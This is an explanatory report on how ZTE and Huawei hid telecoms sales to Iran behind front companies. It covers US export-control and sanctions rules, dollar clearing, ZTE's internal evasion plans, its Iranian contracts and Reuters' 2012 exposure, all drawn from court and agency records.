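# How ZTE and Huawei hid sales to Iran behind front companies

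## The US rules on trade with Iran, and the two companies

ZTE and Huawei are Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment, both based in Shenzhen. In the years around 2010, both used front companies to sell equipment and services to Iran, which was under a US trade embargo. A front company signs, ships or takes payment in its own name to hide another firm's part in a deal. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017, and a jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei in November 2026. The court papers describe in unusual detail how a large company hides forbidden trade. They are therefore useful for the newer question of whether someone could secretly assemble large amounts of AI computing hardware in breach of a rule or agreement that limits it.

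Neither company is American, and no Chinese law stopped them from selling ordinary phone networks to Iran. US law applied to the sales for two reasons. Some of the goods were US-origin items (hardware, software or technology made in the United States), which stay under US export rules when someone abroad resells them. Some of the payments also passed through banks in the United States. The ZTE case is mainly about the goods, while the Iranian part of the Huawei case is mainly about the payments.

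### ZTE and Huawei around 2010

ZTE was the smaller of the two companies, with revenue of about 70 billion yuan in 2010, a little over $10 billion. Its shares traded in Shenzhen and Hong Kong, but its largest shareholder was a holding company majority-owned by state-owned enterprises. It built its phones and network equipment with US chips and software, and bought finished US products to include in the complete networks it sold to phone carriers. It sold worldwide, in markets where dollar contracts were routine.

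Huawei had revenue of about 185 billion yuan (some $28 billion) in 2010, and among makers of network equipment only Ericsson of Sweden was bigger. By 2019 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Charged* called it the largest in the world. Huawei has no outside shareholders. A trade-union body holds nearly all the shares on behalf of employees, and the founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns about one per cent. Huawei also bought US components, and it needed dollar banking for its foreign business. According to the copy of the indictment at the National Security Archive, one bank and its US subsidiary cleared more than $100 million of transactions between about 2010 and 2014 related to Skycom, the Hong Kong company through which Huawei did business in Iran. Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, acknowledged a figure of about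 $100 million in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US jury convicts Huawei in fraud and trade secrets case*.

ZTE pleaded guilty, accepting the facts behind the charges. Huawei contested all the charges at trial and was convicted on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and sanctions violations. Its lawyer said "We fully expect to appeal", as The Business Times' *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* reported, and the judge has set sentencing for 14 September 2027. A verdict settles less than a plea because it establishes guilt on each count but leaves open whether the jurors believed every allegation prosecutors made.

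### Who enforces what

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers economic sanctions, including the embargo on Iran. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, and the Justice Department prosecutes violations. The three departments' *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024) explains how their authority extends to foreigners. OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a company that neither knew nor had reason to know that it was breaking the rules, but a criminal conviction for breaking sanctions or export controls requires a wilful violation. A conviction carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

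A front company lowers the chance that anyone notices the sale. But if someone does, the front is good evidence that the company behind it knew the sale was forbidden, which is usually the hard thing to prove.

A telecoms maker could have asked for permission to export to Iran, but would not have got it. Under the current guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Iran export controls*, humanitarian requests and those for the safety of civil aviation are reviewed case by case, while licences for other purposes "generally will be denied". A company that has OFAC's authorisation for a shipment normally does not need a second one from BIS.

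### One sale, followed through the goods

Suppose a Chinese manufacturer agrees to build a mobile network for an Iranian carrier for $20 million. The manufacturer makes most of the equipment itself, but the contract also includes $3 million of servers from a US company, which will go to Iran in their original boxes. It also includes a $100,000 switch, assembled in Shenzhen, that contains $15,000 of US chips.

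The servers are a simple case because they are of US origin. The export rules cover "All U.S. origin items wherever located", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Sending the servers from Shenzhen to Tehran is a re-export, which means sending a US-origin item from one foreign country to another, and it needs a licence just as a shipment from California would.

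A foreign-made product bound for Iran falls under US export rules if controlled US content makes up more than 10% of its value. For most other destinations the threshold is 25%. The Chinese-made switch, with 15% controlled US content, would therefore fall under the rules if it were sent to Iran but not if it were sent to Kenya. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the calculation leaves out US parts that would not themselves need a licence for the destination, so the percentage for the same product can change depending on where it is sent. For some products, any share is enough. Foreign-made computers above a set performance level, for example, fall under the rules when they go to Iran with certain US chips inside.

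OFAC has a parallel rule in the eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012). It forbids foreigners to re-export US goods that need an export licence if they know or have reason to know that the goods are meant for Iran. It exempts goods that make up less than 10% of the value of a foreign product, and goods that have been "substantially transformed" into something else abroad.

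These are the current rules, but their structure was in place before the sales. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Requirements Policy for Iran* (2009) added licence requirements for re-exports to Iran and noted that they applied in addition to OFAC's comprehensive embargo. The controls have since expanded. A rule in force since July 2024, which FR Tracker reproduces, revised the controls on goods made abroad with US software or technology and bound for Iran.

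To carry out the contract, the manufacturer first needs servers from a US supplier, which may not sell them if it knows or has reason to know that they are going to Iran. The manufacturer therefore hides the destination by naming a Chinese end user or having a front company place the order. The supplier copies the false end user into its export papers and unknowingly misleads US customs.

In 2021, OFAC settled a case of this kind with Alfa Laval Middle East, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, for $415,695. The company had conspired with firms in Dubai and Iran to get storage-tank cleaning units from a US company, and the export documents falsely listed a Dubai company as the end user.

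The manufacturer can also sell to Iran without having lied to its supplier. It may have bought the servers for Chinese customers and have them in a warehouse when the Iranian order arrives. It still needs a licence before it ships them. An unlicensed sale of this kind is harder to catch, because the supplier's records are truthful and don't show any link to Iran.

A Chinese customs declaration ties a shipper to particular goods and a destination, so a manufacturer worried about a later US inquiry would rather have somebody else's name on it. Chinese officials do not enforce the US embargo, and telling them the truth breaks no US rule in itself. Sending the goods through a third country adds paperwork but does not change how US law applies. The three departments give a similar example in which an exporter sends an item to a distributor in the Emirates, who passes it on to Iran. US law treats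 the whole journey as a shipment to Iran, and the exporter and distributor may both be liable.

Finally, a company hiding sales to Iran has to deceive investigators. If a packing list leaks and US officials ask the manufacturer what it sold, a truthful answer exposes the scheme. Lying keeps the scheme going for a while, but lying to US investigators is a separate crime, even if the original shipment turns out to have been lawful. ZTE's guilty plea covered this kind of deception as well as the exports.

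### The same sale, followed through the money

If the manufacturer removes the US content by replacing the servers with Chinese ones and redesigning the switch, the export rules no longer apply, but the contract is still in dollars.

Dollar clearing is the settlement of dollar payments through banks in the United States, even when payer and payee are both abroad. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the process in *United States v. Guanghua* (2025), a North Korean sanctions case, and its description fits the invented sale well. Suppose the Iranian carrier pays through a trading company with an account at a bank in Dubai, and the seller has an account at a bank in Hong Kong. Both banks hold dollar accounts at a third bank, in New York. The Dubai bank deducts the money from the trading company's account and instructs the New York bank, which moves the sum from the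 Dubai bank's account to the Hong Kong bank's. The Hong Kong bank then credits the seller.

The New York bank has performed a service for the benefit of Iran, which the embargo forbids. The seller has caused it to do so, even though neither company has dealt with anyone in the United States.

The manufacturer has to hide the Iranian sale from two banks. The Hong Kong bank needs its account in New York and will not want to put it at risk, so it asks its customers whether they do business with Iran. The manufacturer must say no, or say that it doesn't own the company dealing with Iran. The New York bank sees only the payment instruction. It will stop the transfer if the instruction mentions Iran, so the instruction has to name the Dubai trading company and a front company in Hong Kong. Prosecutors in New York described such a scheme in their case against Reza Zarrab, a Turkish-Iranian businessman.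 According to Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion To Dismiss*, he allegedly had references to Iran removed from messages sent to US clearing banks.

Deceiving a bank can also lead to a second charge, bank fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of 30 years. The Washington court read that offence broadly. The defendant does not have to speak to the US bank, as long as the false statement would "naturally reach" it, so a lie told in Hong Kong can be fraud on a bank in New York. The bank does not have to lose any money.

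Dollar payments are riskier for the seller than shipments because US investigators can trace them more easily. Shipping papers may be kept in Shenzhen and Tehran, out of a US prosecutor's reach, but every dollar payment cleared through New York is recorded by a bank in the United States. The seller could avoid the New York bank by invoicing in euros or yuan, though this would be a disadvantage for a company that sells and borrows around the world.

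All this was probably less clear to a telecoms company in 2010 than the rule on goods. The sanctions statute had made it an offence to cause a violation since 2007, but OFAC's own Iran regulations did not say so until October 2012. The older text, printed in GPO (2012), confined the ban on evasion to US persons and to transactions within the United States, a limit that the October 2012 version dropped. For years OFAC mostly pursued the foreign banks that handled such payments. In 2017 it penalised a foreign company outside finance for starting them, apparently for the first time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *OFAC Breaks New Ground By Penalizing Non-U.S. Companies* (2017).

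That company, TransTel of Singapore, resembles the invented manufacturer. It had contracts to install telecommunications equipment for Iranian energy projects, and it had promised its Singapore bank in writing not to route any Iran-related transactions through the bank. It then sent dollar payments connected with the contracts anyway. Sanction Law (2024) recounts OFAC's allegation that these payments caused at least six financial institutions to break the embargo.

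A third, less important basis for applying US law is that the embargo covers US persons wherever they are. Prosecutors charged that Skycom had employed at least one US citizen in Iran.

### Three tools of different force

A licence requirement applies to a particular transaction. If BIS refuses the licence for the servers, the manufacturer loses that sale but can still buy US servers for its customers in China.

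The Entity List names foreign parties to whom nobody may send items covered by the US export rules without a licence. According to CISA's *De minimis Regulation*, this applies to all such items, including ones that would otherwise need no licence. BIS usually refuses the licences but can grant them, so a listed company may keep some of its supplies. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. In 2020 BIS extended the restriction to certain goods made abroad with US technology. In 2023 the US disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over allegations that it had kept supplying Huawei after its two main competitors stopped.

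A denial order is harsher. It bars a company from taking part in any transaction in items covered by US export rules, whether as seller, buyer or go-between. This can halt production at an equipment maker that uses US chips. BIS can also suspend a denial order, as it did with Seagate, and activate it if the company breaks the terms of its settlement. ZTE had a suspended order from 2017, and BIS activated it in 2018.

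### Does the law reach too far?

China's government regards this as an abuse and calls it "long-arm jurisdiction". It accepts UN Security Council sanctions but rejects those that one country imposes alone. Chinese officials have accused Washington of "economic bullying" over the Huawei prosecution, the Star Tribune reported. After the verdict, the foreign ministry again opposed the "suppressing" of Chinese companies, according to The Standard's *Beijing slams US for 'suppressing' Chinese firms after Huawei conviction*.

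Under US law, a criminal statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. Huawei's lawyers argued in a motion that several of the fraud counts concerned foreign statements between foreign parties, and that US wires were only incidental. Judge Ann Donnelly rejected the motion in July 2025. According to American Banker's *Judge clears way for Huawei bank fraud trial*, she thought the question should be decided at trial, but found that the indictment adequately alleged a domestic offence because the alleged schemes used American subsidiaries and dollar clearing.

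The US generally replies that it claims no power over trade between China and Iran as such, only over US goods and US banks. The three departments summarize the rule on goods as "the law follows the goods."

The reply is stronger for goods than for money. A company that wants to avoid US export rules can, at least in principle, buy its servers elsewhere, and American servers in Tehran are a substantial link to the United States. A payment cleared through New York is a much weaker link, and companies that trade internationally can hardly avoid dollars. The Washington judge acknowledged that the motions before her tested "the outer limits" of the government's power to prosecute people acting abroad, but she let the bank fraud and sanctions charges stand, as the New York court had done with Zarrab. These rulings, like Judge Donnelly's, came before trial, when a judge has to assume that the facts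 in the indictment are true. Huawei's appeal, if it goes ahead, could put the argument to a higher court with a full trial record.

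## ZTE's written plan for using front companies

When BIS put ZTE on the Entity List in March 2016, it also published two internal ZTE papers. In "Report Regarding Comprehensive Reorganization and Standardization of the Company Export Control Related Matters", ZTE staff warned the company's leaders how much trouble its business in embargoed countries could bring. "Proposal for Import and Export Control Risk Avoidance" set out how ZTE could keep sending US goods to Iran through front companies. The two papers were the main grounds for the listing, according to Iran Watch's *Documents Pertaining to the Addition of ZTE Corporation and Related Entities* (2016).

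### Dates, signatures and secrecy markings

The Report dates from August 2011 and begins "Dear company leaders". Several top officials, including ZTE's president, Shi Lirong, apparently signed it. ZTE marked it "Top Secret" and forbade anyone to circulate it abroad without the company's permission. Reuters reviewed some of the documents before BIS released them, and Fortune's *U.S. Government Preparing to Crack Down on Chinese Tech Firm* (2016) carried the Reuters account.

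ZTE's legal department oversaw the Proposal, which is undated and marked "Top Secret Highly Confidential". The Report called for preventive measures "immediately" and the Proposal consists of such measures, so the Proposal may well have come after the Report, but this is a guess.

In a 2018 order against ZTE, the US Department of Commerce mentioned an internal memorandum about evading US export controls. Several employees had signed it, and it named others as "project core member[s]" of the scheme. The memorandum is probably the Report. If so, ZTE already had a project team for the evasion in the summer of 2011.

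BIS posted both papers in Mandarin and English. Capacity Media's *US threatens trade war on ZTE over exports to Iran* noted that it was at first unclear whether the English versions came from ZTE. BIS called the front companies "detached" companies, the New York Times called them "cut-off" companies and OFAC called them "isolation companies". All three terms are probably translations of one Chinese word, *geduan*, which means to partition or cut off.

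### What ZTE told its own leaders

ZTE had projects under way in Iran, Sudan, North Korea, Syria and Cuba, which the Report called the five major embargoed countries. All of these projects depended to some extent on items bought from the United States. That admission alone is strong evidence of a violation, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would not have licensed the re-exports. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2016), the rule that announced ZTE's listing, cited the Report as an indication that ZTE had already re-exported controlled items to sanctioned countries.

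ZTE used code letters for some of the countries. Capacity Media quoted a sentence about the company's large business in "Z group countries such as YL and GB", apparently Iran and Cuba. The letters are the initials of the two syllables in each country's Chinese name, Yilang and Guba, so anyone who read Chinese could easily have decoded them. "Z group" was a label from an older version of the US export regulations. A reader of a legal blog noticed other obsolete labels in ZTE's papers and concluded that the scheme must be twenty years old. The drafters seem more likely to have used an outdated summary of US law.

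The drafters worried most about the project in Iran, where ZTE had contracted to expand the Telecommunication Company of Iran's network. They called it the "biggest risk" (Mozur, 2016, *U.S. Restricts Sales to ZTE, Saying It Breached Sanctions*). They feared that the United States would put ZTE on a "Blacklist" and that the company would then lose its supply of US products. BIS did almost exactly this less than five years later.

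Losing its US suppliers would have been serious for ZTE, which acknowledged in the Proposal that many of its chips and much of its software came from them. By 2016 they provided 43% of the inputs for the handsets and network equipment it made in China, and it bought more than $450 million of US goods a quarter, according to Bloomberg figures in Akin Gump's *U.S. Export Controls Restrictions Imposed on Chinese Telecommunications Giant ZTE* (2016). ZTE could have avoided this risk by leaving Iran, or at least by leaving US goods out of what it sold there. The front companies were a way to keep both its Iranian customers and its US suppliers.

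About seven months before Reuters published its first article on ZTE's sales to Iran, the drafters wrote that the company could face an investigation at any time. Steptoe, a law firm, noted that ZTE knew of the risk partly from an on-site BIS inspection and partly from suppliers who suspected it of illicit trade. ZTE responded to these warnings by planning better concealment.

Another risk, unrelated to Iran, was that research staff often carried data between ZTE's US research centres and China. The drafters wrote that this "already severely violates the law". They did not name the law, but carrying controlled technical data to China may count as an export that needs a licence.

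The Report is useful to a prosecutor mainly as evidence that ZTE acted wilfully. ZTE could hardly claim to have misunderstood a complicated body of American law, as a foreign company usually can, after its president had signed a paper listing the embargoed countries and the likely penalties. In *Lesson Learned or Business as Usual?*, a study for Iran Watch, Goodson and Lincy (2017) cited both papers as evidence that the company knew what the law required.

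### Two routes to Iran

ZTE considered more than one arrangement in the Proposal. BIS concentrated on a route in which three companies close to ZTE divided the work:

- ZTE Kangxun, a subsidiary in Shenzhen, would buy the controlled US goods and pass them to a Chinese trading company.
- Beijing 8-Star, which ZTE abbreviated to "8S", would be the trading company. It would sign the contracts with the Iranian customers and send the goods from China to Iran. It would also buy some controlled goods itself.
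- ZTE Parsian, an affiliate in Tehran that appears as "ZTE YL", would supply engineering services to the customers who received the goods.

Export Law Blog's *ZTE Zells ZTE Zhells by the Zeashore* (2016) summarized the other, longer route. It used two Chinese companies, each with a different, supposedly independent Chinese owner, and a third company in Dubai. The first Chinese company would buy the US parts and sell them to the second, which would sell them to the Dubai company. The Dubai company would then sell them to Iran.

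The $3 million of American servers in the previous section's hypothetical contract illustrate how the two routes differ. On the 8-Star route, the US supplier's files would show a sale to Kangxun, a company with ZTE in its name. Kangxun's books would show a sale to 8-Star, and 8-Star's export papers would show Iran as the destination. An investigator who found the servers in Tehran would need two steps to trace them to ZTE, both through records in China.

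On the Dubai route, the same investigator would find an invoice from a trading company in the Emirates. With help from the authorities there, the investigator might learn where in China that company had bought the servers, but would then need the records of two more Chinese companies to trace the servers to the American supplier. ZTE would not appear anywhere as buyer or seller. Starting from the supplier would be no easier, because it would have sold to an obscure Chinese firm that declared no plan to export.

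ZTE staff wrote that the "biggest advantage" of one model was that it would be "harder for the U.S. Government to trace" the controlled goods and find out where they really went. They added that ZTE would "in formality" have no part in business with Iran.

The second point gave little legal protection, since US law covers the goods' whole journey to Tehran, whoever's name is on the invoices. The blog mocked ZTE for relying on this formality, which is fair as a matter of law. But being hard to trace is still a practical advantage, because US investigators who cannot get the intermediary companies' records may never find out whom to charge.

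The longer route had drawbacks too. ZTE wrote that it had to make the front companies "operate independently" and also "effectively control them". This is perhaps better described as a trade-off than as an oxymoron, the blog's word for it. A front company that has bought $3 million of servers owns them, and if it were really independent it could raise the price, sell them elsewhere or talk to the authorities. ZTE therefore needed some hold over each company. But such a hold usually depends on money, instructions or borrowed staff, which leave records of their own. With three front companies in a row, ZTE would have had three such relationships to hide.

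A front company with no visible connection to ZTE could also have trouble buying from US suppliers. Goodson and Lincy, drawing on the facts ZTE accepted in its guilty plea, explain that ZTE had no success with 8-Star because US exporters did not know the company and hesitated to deal with it. The first company on the Dubai route would presumably have met the same reluctance. Kangxun could buy more easily, but only because suppliers could see its connection to ZTE, which also meant that its purchases could be traced to ZTE.

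Neither route did much to hide the work in Iran itself. A phone network needs engineers to install and maintain it, and ZTE planned to send its own affiliate. The risk was limited because ZTE's presence in Iran was no secret and much of the equipment there was openly its own. ZTE mainly had to hide how American goods had come to be installed alongside that equipment.

### The rival called F7

In the August 2011 Report, ZTE also discussed a competitor it called "F7", partly as a model and partly as a warning. The New York Times reported on the passage two weeks after BIS released the papers, and Kekenet's *中兴内部文件曝光 华为被拖下水* (2016) reprints the article in English and Chinese.

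According to ZTE, F7 had found partners that worked for it in embargoed countries and that it could present as independent. One was a large information-technology company "serving as its agent to sign contracts for projects in embargoed countries". The Chinese text uses "contracting party" instead of "agent", which is more exact because it means the partner signed as principal, in its own name. ZTE thought this partner had good credentials and could "cut off risks more effectively" than ZTE could. An established company has customers, credit and a trading history, so it avoids the problem ZTE had with 8-Star, though it is presumably harder to control.

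F7 had also hired people who understood US law, including an export-control specialist from Texas Instruments and a Chinese-American lawyer, and had placed compliance experts in its joint ventures.

The warning concerned F7's attempts to buy companies in the United States, which ZTE believed American officials had blocked partly because of F7's projects in embargoed countries. ZTE may have been wrong. If F7 was Huawei, US officials' best-known objection to it was the suspicion that it worked with Chinese intelligence, as Morris (2016) pointed out in *Documents Implicate China's Huawei in Concealing Sanctioned Trade*. Huawei has always denied working with Chinese intelligence. It also did some of its business in embargoed countries openly. In September 2015, for example, it signed an agreement with Syria's communications ministry.

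Two details suggest that F7 was Huawei. F7 tried to buy an American company called 3Leaf in 2010 and ran into official opposition. Huawei agreed to buy major assets of 3Leaf that same year and gave up in February 2011 for the same reason. F7 also had a joint venture with the American security company Symantec, as Huawei did until 2012. No other Chinese competitor of ZTE's seems to fit either detail. Huawei declined to comment, and ZTE's officials would not discuss who F7 was.

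F7 was therefore almost certainly Huawei. The evidence about F7's conduct is much weaker, because it comes from a rival, and ZTE's legal department had collected some of the information in ways the drafters did not explain. The Times warned that it could not tell how accurate the account was. Huawei's conviction in 2026 does not confirm it either, because the Iranian charges concerned Skycom, which does not obviously match the large information-technology company that ZTE described. The passage is better evidence that ZTE's managers believed their biggest competitor was already using front companies. They may have concluded that the practice was normal for a firm like theirs.

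### Why write it down?

ZTE wrote down its plan to break the law, even though its lawyers must have known that this was riskier than leaving it unwritten. We can only infer the company's reasons.

ZTE probably put the plan in writing partly because a company with tens of thousands of employees could hardly coordinate such a scheme by word of mouth. A purchasing subsidiary in Shenzhen, a trading company in Beijing and an affiliate in Tehran had to act in the right order, and ZTE's lawyers and sales staff had to know which company would sign what. Goodson and Lincy recount that executives assigned a committee to find suitable front companies.

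The staff also needed a decision from the company's leaders, since middle managers who would have to deceive American suppliers had good reason to want the president's signature first. They addressed the Report to those leaders, and senior people signed it. OFAC later found that the highest levels of ZTE's management had developed and approved the scheme.

ZTE's staff may not have thought they were planning a crime. Selling phone networks to Iran was legal in China, and "risk avoidance" is ordinary legal-department language. They may have seen American export controls as a foreign risk to manage, much as an exporter manages tariffs or exchange rates.

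ZTE also expected the papers to stay in China. Their secrecy markings show that the company understood the danger of a leak but thought it could prevent one. This was poor judgment because, according to the Report itself, ZTE employees regularly carried data across the US border.

ZTE's memorandum gave US agents proof of the company's intentions and the names of people to question. According to the Commerce Department's 2018 order, the people agents wanted to interview included those who had signed the memorandum and those it listed as core members of the project.

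### How BIS got the papers and why it published them

BIS did not explain in the 2016 rule how it got the papers. Its investigators obtained them during an inquiry that began after Reuters reported on ZTE's Iranian contracts in 2012, but that does not show whether the papers came from a search, an informant or ZTE itself.

The only specific explanation published is a weak one from Wccftech, a technology news site. It described what it took to be an internal report on the 2018 supply ban by the Chinese agency that supervises state-owned enterprises. The agency complained that a secretary to ZTE's chairman had travelled with a computer containing details of sales to Iran, and that US customs had seized it. The story is plausible, given how often ZTE's people travelled, but it is second-hand and doesn't identify either of the two papers, only details of sales.

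BIS rarely releases evidence when it adds a company to the Entity List, and lawyers at both Steptoe and Akin Gump remarked on how unusual it was to put a company's own incriminating documents online. BIS did not have to publish them. A committee of officials from several departments can list a company by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe", on specific facts, that the company has acted against US interests. The company gets no advance notice. BIS explained in the rule that a warning would encourage companies to stock up before the listing or prepare new names and addresses.

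BIS gave no reason for publishing the documents, but ZTE's size probably had something to do with it. ZTE was a large customer of well-known American companies, which were about to lose sales, and Beijing was certain to protest. The documents made it difficult to call the listing arbitrary. China's foreign ministry did protest, and The Diplomat quoted its spokesman as "firmly opposed" to the use of US domestic law against Chinese companies. The ministry objected to American jurisdiction and did not address whether ZTE had done what the documents described. ZTE said it was cooperating with US authorities but did not comment on the documents.

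TelecomTV's headline, *Documents prove ZTE DID bust Iranian sanctions*, slightly overstated the case. The Report was strong evidence that US goods had gone to embargoed countries, since ZTE's own staff had written that the projects depended on those goods. The Proposal was evidence only of a plan. A senior Commerce Department official declined at the time to say whether ZTE had carried it out, and BIS wrote only that the company had "planned and organized" the scheme. Firmer confirmation came with the guilty plea.

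### A listing that hardly interrupted supply

The Entity List entry took effect on 8 March 2016 and covered ZTE, Kangxun, 8-Star and ZTE Parsian, with a presumption that BIS would refuse any licence. Goods already on their way could still be delivered. ZTE's shares stopped trading in Hong Kong and Shenzhen, and the company postponed its annual results.

Sixteen days later, in connection with a request to remove or change the listing, BIS issued a temporary general licence that let suppliers resume shipments without applying case by case. Akin Gump's *BIS Grants Temporary Relief for Two ZTE Companies and their Suppliers* explains that the licence covered ZTE and Kangxun but not 8-Star or ZTE Parsian. Suppliers still needed a licence wherever other export rules required one, as they had before the listing, so Goodson and Lincy overstated the relief when they wrote that it freed the two companies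 from any US trade restrictions.

The first licence ran to 30 June. BIS extended it repeatedly, the second time in August (WSGR, *Second Continuation of General License for Exports, Reexports, and Transfers to ZTE*, 2016). It stayed in force until BIS took ZTE and Kangxun off the list on 29 March 2017, after the guilty plea. ZTE had been on the list for more than a year but had gone without its normal American supplies for little more than two weeks.

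Goodson and Lincy doubted that the penalties would deter anyone, partly because the relief came so quickly. But a licence that expires every few months gives the company a strong reason to cooperate, because BIS can end it by not renewing it. ZTE agreed to plead guilty within a year of the listing. The relief also spared ZTE's suppliers, who had broken no rule, a loss of more than $450 million a quarter.

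BIS removed ZTE from the list and added Shi Lirong, by then its former chief executive, on the same day, according to JD Supra. Baker McKenzie noted that 8-Star and ZTE Parsian stayed on the list. But American exporters had already been unwilling to deal with 8-Star in 2011, and Goodson and Lincy found that at least two companies ZTE had actually used to supply US goods to Iran and North Korea had never been listed.

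## ZTE's Iranian contracts and their exposure in 2012

In late 2010 ZTE signed two large contracts for Iranian phone networks. Both assigned Beijing 8-Star, the trading company from ZTE's written plan, to supply the American parts. Most of the detail comes from two documents from March 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Factual Resume* is the statement of facts ZTE accepted when it pleaded guilty. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* covers much the same events and names the Iranian customers, whom prosecutors left anonymous.

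### The contract with the Telecommunication Company of Iran

The Telecommunication Company of Iran (TCI) had a monopoly on the country's landlines, and until 2010 it was also the largest mobile operator and internet provider. Its owners were the Iranian government and a private consortium with reported ties to the Revolutionary Guards. ZTE reached an initial agreement on 23 February 2010 to expand TCI's networks within three years, and the two companies signed the supply contract on 28 December. The price was €98.6 million, or about $130 million, and an amendment later raised it to about $160 million. A final amendment kept the price the same but cut the amount of ZTE-made equipment and added more US-origin items.

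TCI, ZTE, ZTE Parsian and 8-Star signed the contract. ZTE Parsian would provide services and locally bought materials. 8-Star would provide "relevant third-party equipment", which mostly meant parts covered by US export law. ZTE would supply its own products, manage the whole network and collect the money.

Much of the order was ordinary equipment such as switches, routers, broadband gear and mobile base stations, but it also included ZXMT, a surveillance system that ZTE made itself and marketed as "Invisible to the targets". Reuters described the system in a March 2012 report, which NDTV reprinted as *Chinese firm helps Iran spy on citizens*. Mahmoud Tadjallimehr, a former telecoms project manager in Iran, told Reuters that it could locate users and intercept their calls, text messages, emails, chats and web browsing across the country. The system used deep packet inspection, a technique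 for reading the data packets that cross a network. An operator can use it to reassemble emails, block some kinds of traffic or alter a web page before it reaches the reader.

Most countries, including the United States, require phone companies to give the police access to communications, so selling an interception system was not unusual in itself. But ZTE was expanding in Iran, while Ericsson and Nokia Siemens Networks had said they would reduce their business there after the mass protests of 2009.

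ZTE's legal trouble came from American goods elsewhere in the order, though the surveillance system, ZXMT, attracted most of the attention. Selling ZXMT probably did not break US law. A former ZTE engineer told Reuters that it used no American parts or software, but prosecutors later wrote, incorrectly, that Reuters had reported US components in it.

The other contract was with Ertebatat Tamin Shams Novin, or Tamin, which held Iran's third mobile licence. The framework agreement of 22 November 2010 had a headline value of €1.45 billion, but ZTE had only part of the work. Tamin's first purchase order was for about $165 million and roughly 1,000 mobile sites. By April 2012 the two companies had cut the number of sites to 130 without changing the price, and the plea papers do not explain why.

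ZTE could not easily have left out the American goods. OFAC found that many had no suitable foreign substitute, and that the Iranian customers asked for US products even when they had no technical need for them. ZTE's willingness to supply these goods helped it win the contracts.

### A front company that did not do the shipping

Two ZTE employees registered 8-Star in 2009 as a side business. ZTE chose it for the Iranian trade in 2010, then gave it capital and took control.

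Suppliers' reluctance to deal with 8-Star was not the only problem. ZTE also expected Chinese customs and port officers to stop 8-Star's shipments often, because Hong Kong's port authorities had already confiscated ZTE's goods four times on their way to places that were not allowed to receive them.

ZTE therefore changed to what OFAC calls a "partial isolation plan". The companies' internal paperwork still listed 8-Star as the shipper of the American goods, but ZTE bought and shipped them itself, expecting that a well-known manufacturer's containers would attract less suspicion. 8-Star sent Iran foreign-made goods equal in value to the American goods hidden in ZTE's packages. OFAC does not say whom these decoy shipments were meant to fool, but they would at least have made 8-Star's exports look correct to anyone who checked only their total value.

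This was nearly the reverse of how a front company normally works. ZTE took the risk of handling the goods, while 8-Star did so only on paper. In the 2011 proposal to ZTE's leaders, staff wrote that the company was doing most of the work itself and that "the risk cut-off is not effective".

### The shipment of 23 July 2011

ZTE's largest shipment to TCI before the scheme became public left on 23 July 2011. The goods had cost ZTE $5.9 million, including $4.0 million for US-origin items. Those items made up just over a third, by value, of the American goods it sent to TCI between 2010 and 2012. Prosecutors give only the date and value of each shipment, so what follows assumes that ZTE handled this one as the plea papers and the OFAC settlement describe for the contract as a whole.

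ZTE bought the American goods in bulk each month for all its contracts around the world, knowing that some would go to Iran. An American supplier would have seen a routine order from a large customer, with nothing to connect any particular server to Iran. Even if its contract with ZTE forbade resale to Iran, as IBM's did, the supplier had no practical way to check. Prosecutors do not name the suppliers, and the formal charge, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information*, describes the goods only as servers, switches, routers and other network parts.

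ZTE then packed the American items with its own products and prepared two packing lists. The list on the outside, which customs and port officers would inspect, left out the American goods. The list inside the package included them because TCI and ZTE's staff in Iran had to know what they were receiving.

The customs declaration was also incomplete. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, ZTE did not "specifically identify" the American items on the form. The department's announcement of the plea, *ZTE Corporation Pleads Guilty for Violating U.S. Sanctions by Sending U.S.-Origin Items*, goes further and states that ZTE did not include them at all. Under the first wording, ZTE could have covered them with a vague description such as "network equipment". Neither the plea papers nor the OFAC settlement gives the port, the carrier or the route.

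TCI paid ZTE, not 8-Star. It made the first of three advance payments on 21 July, two days before the shipment left, and had paid about $27 million by the end of August. It paid another $41 million in March and April 2013 for goods it had received by March 2012. The $68 million total covered services as well as equipment. The equipment had cost ZTE about $20 million, which leaves a wide margin, though nobody has published what the services cost. The two documents don't include the names of the banks that handled the payments or the amount 8-Star earned for the use of its name.

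According to shipment records, ZTE sent TCI more than 40 shipments, containing about $1.2 million of American goods, before the two companies signed the contract in December 2010. The earliest left that January, before even the initial agreement. These shipments may have belonged to older orders, but prosecutors counted them with the rest and did not explain why they came before the contract.

### What Reuters could and could not prove

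Steve Stecklow of Reuters led the reporting that exposed the trade. The first article appeared on 22 March 2012 and drew on the TCI contract and a 907-page ZTE packing list. Reuters did not say where it got them. The list was dated 24 July 2011, one day after the large shipment, and its contents resemble those of the inside list that OFAC describes. It may well be the list for that shipment, but no published document links the two.

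The list included products from Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Oracle, Cisco, Dell, Juniper and Symantec. Many were ordinary office goods, such as printers, flat-screen monitors, Windows software and anti-virus programs. All the American companies told Reuters they had known nothing about the TCI deal, and several began internal investigations. Hewlett-Packard said its distribution contracts prohibited sales to Iran.

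With the contract and the packing list, Reuters could show that ZTE had agreed to equip a government-controlled Iranian company and had listed American products for delivery under the deal. It had less evidence that anyone had broken the law. Reuters warned, in a report carried by NDTV, that many of the products, and possibly all, did not need an export licence. Cisco said the same about its products and added that distributors could resell them without its knowledge. Reuters had also not seen the annex that set out which goods 8-Star was to supply. The packing list did not prove that the goods had arrived or show what ZTE had told its suppliers.

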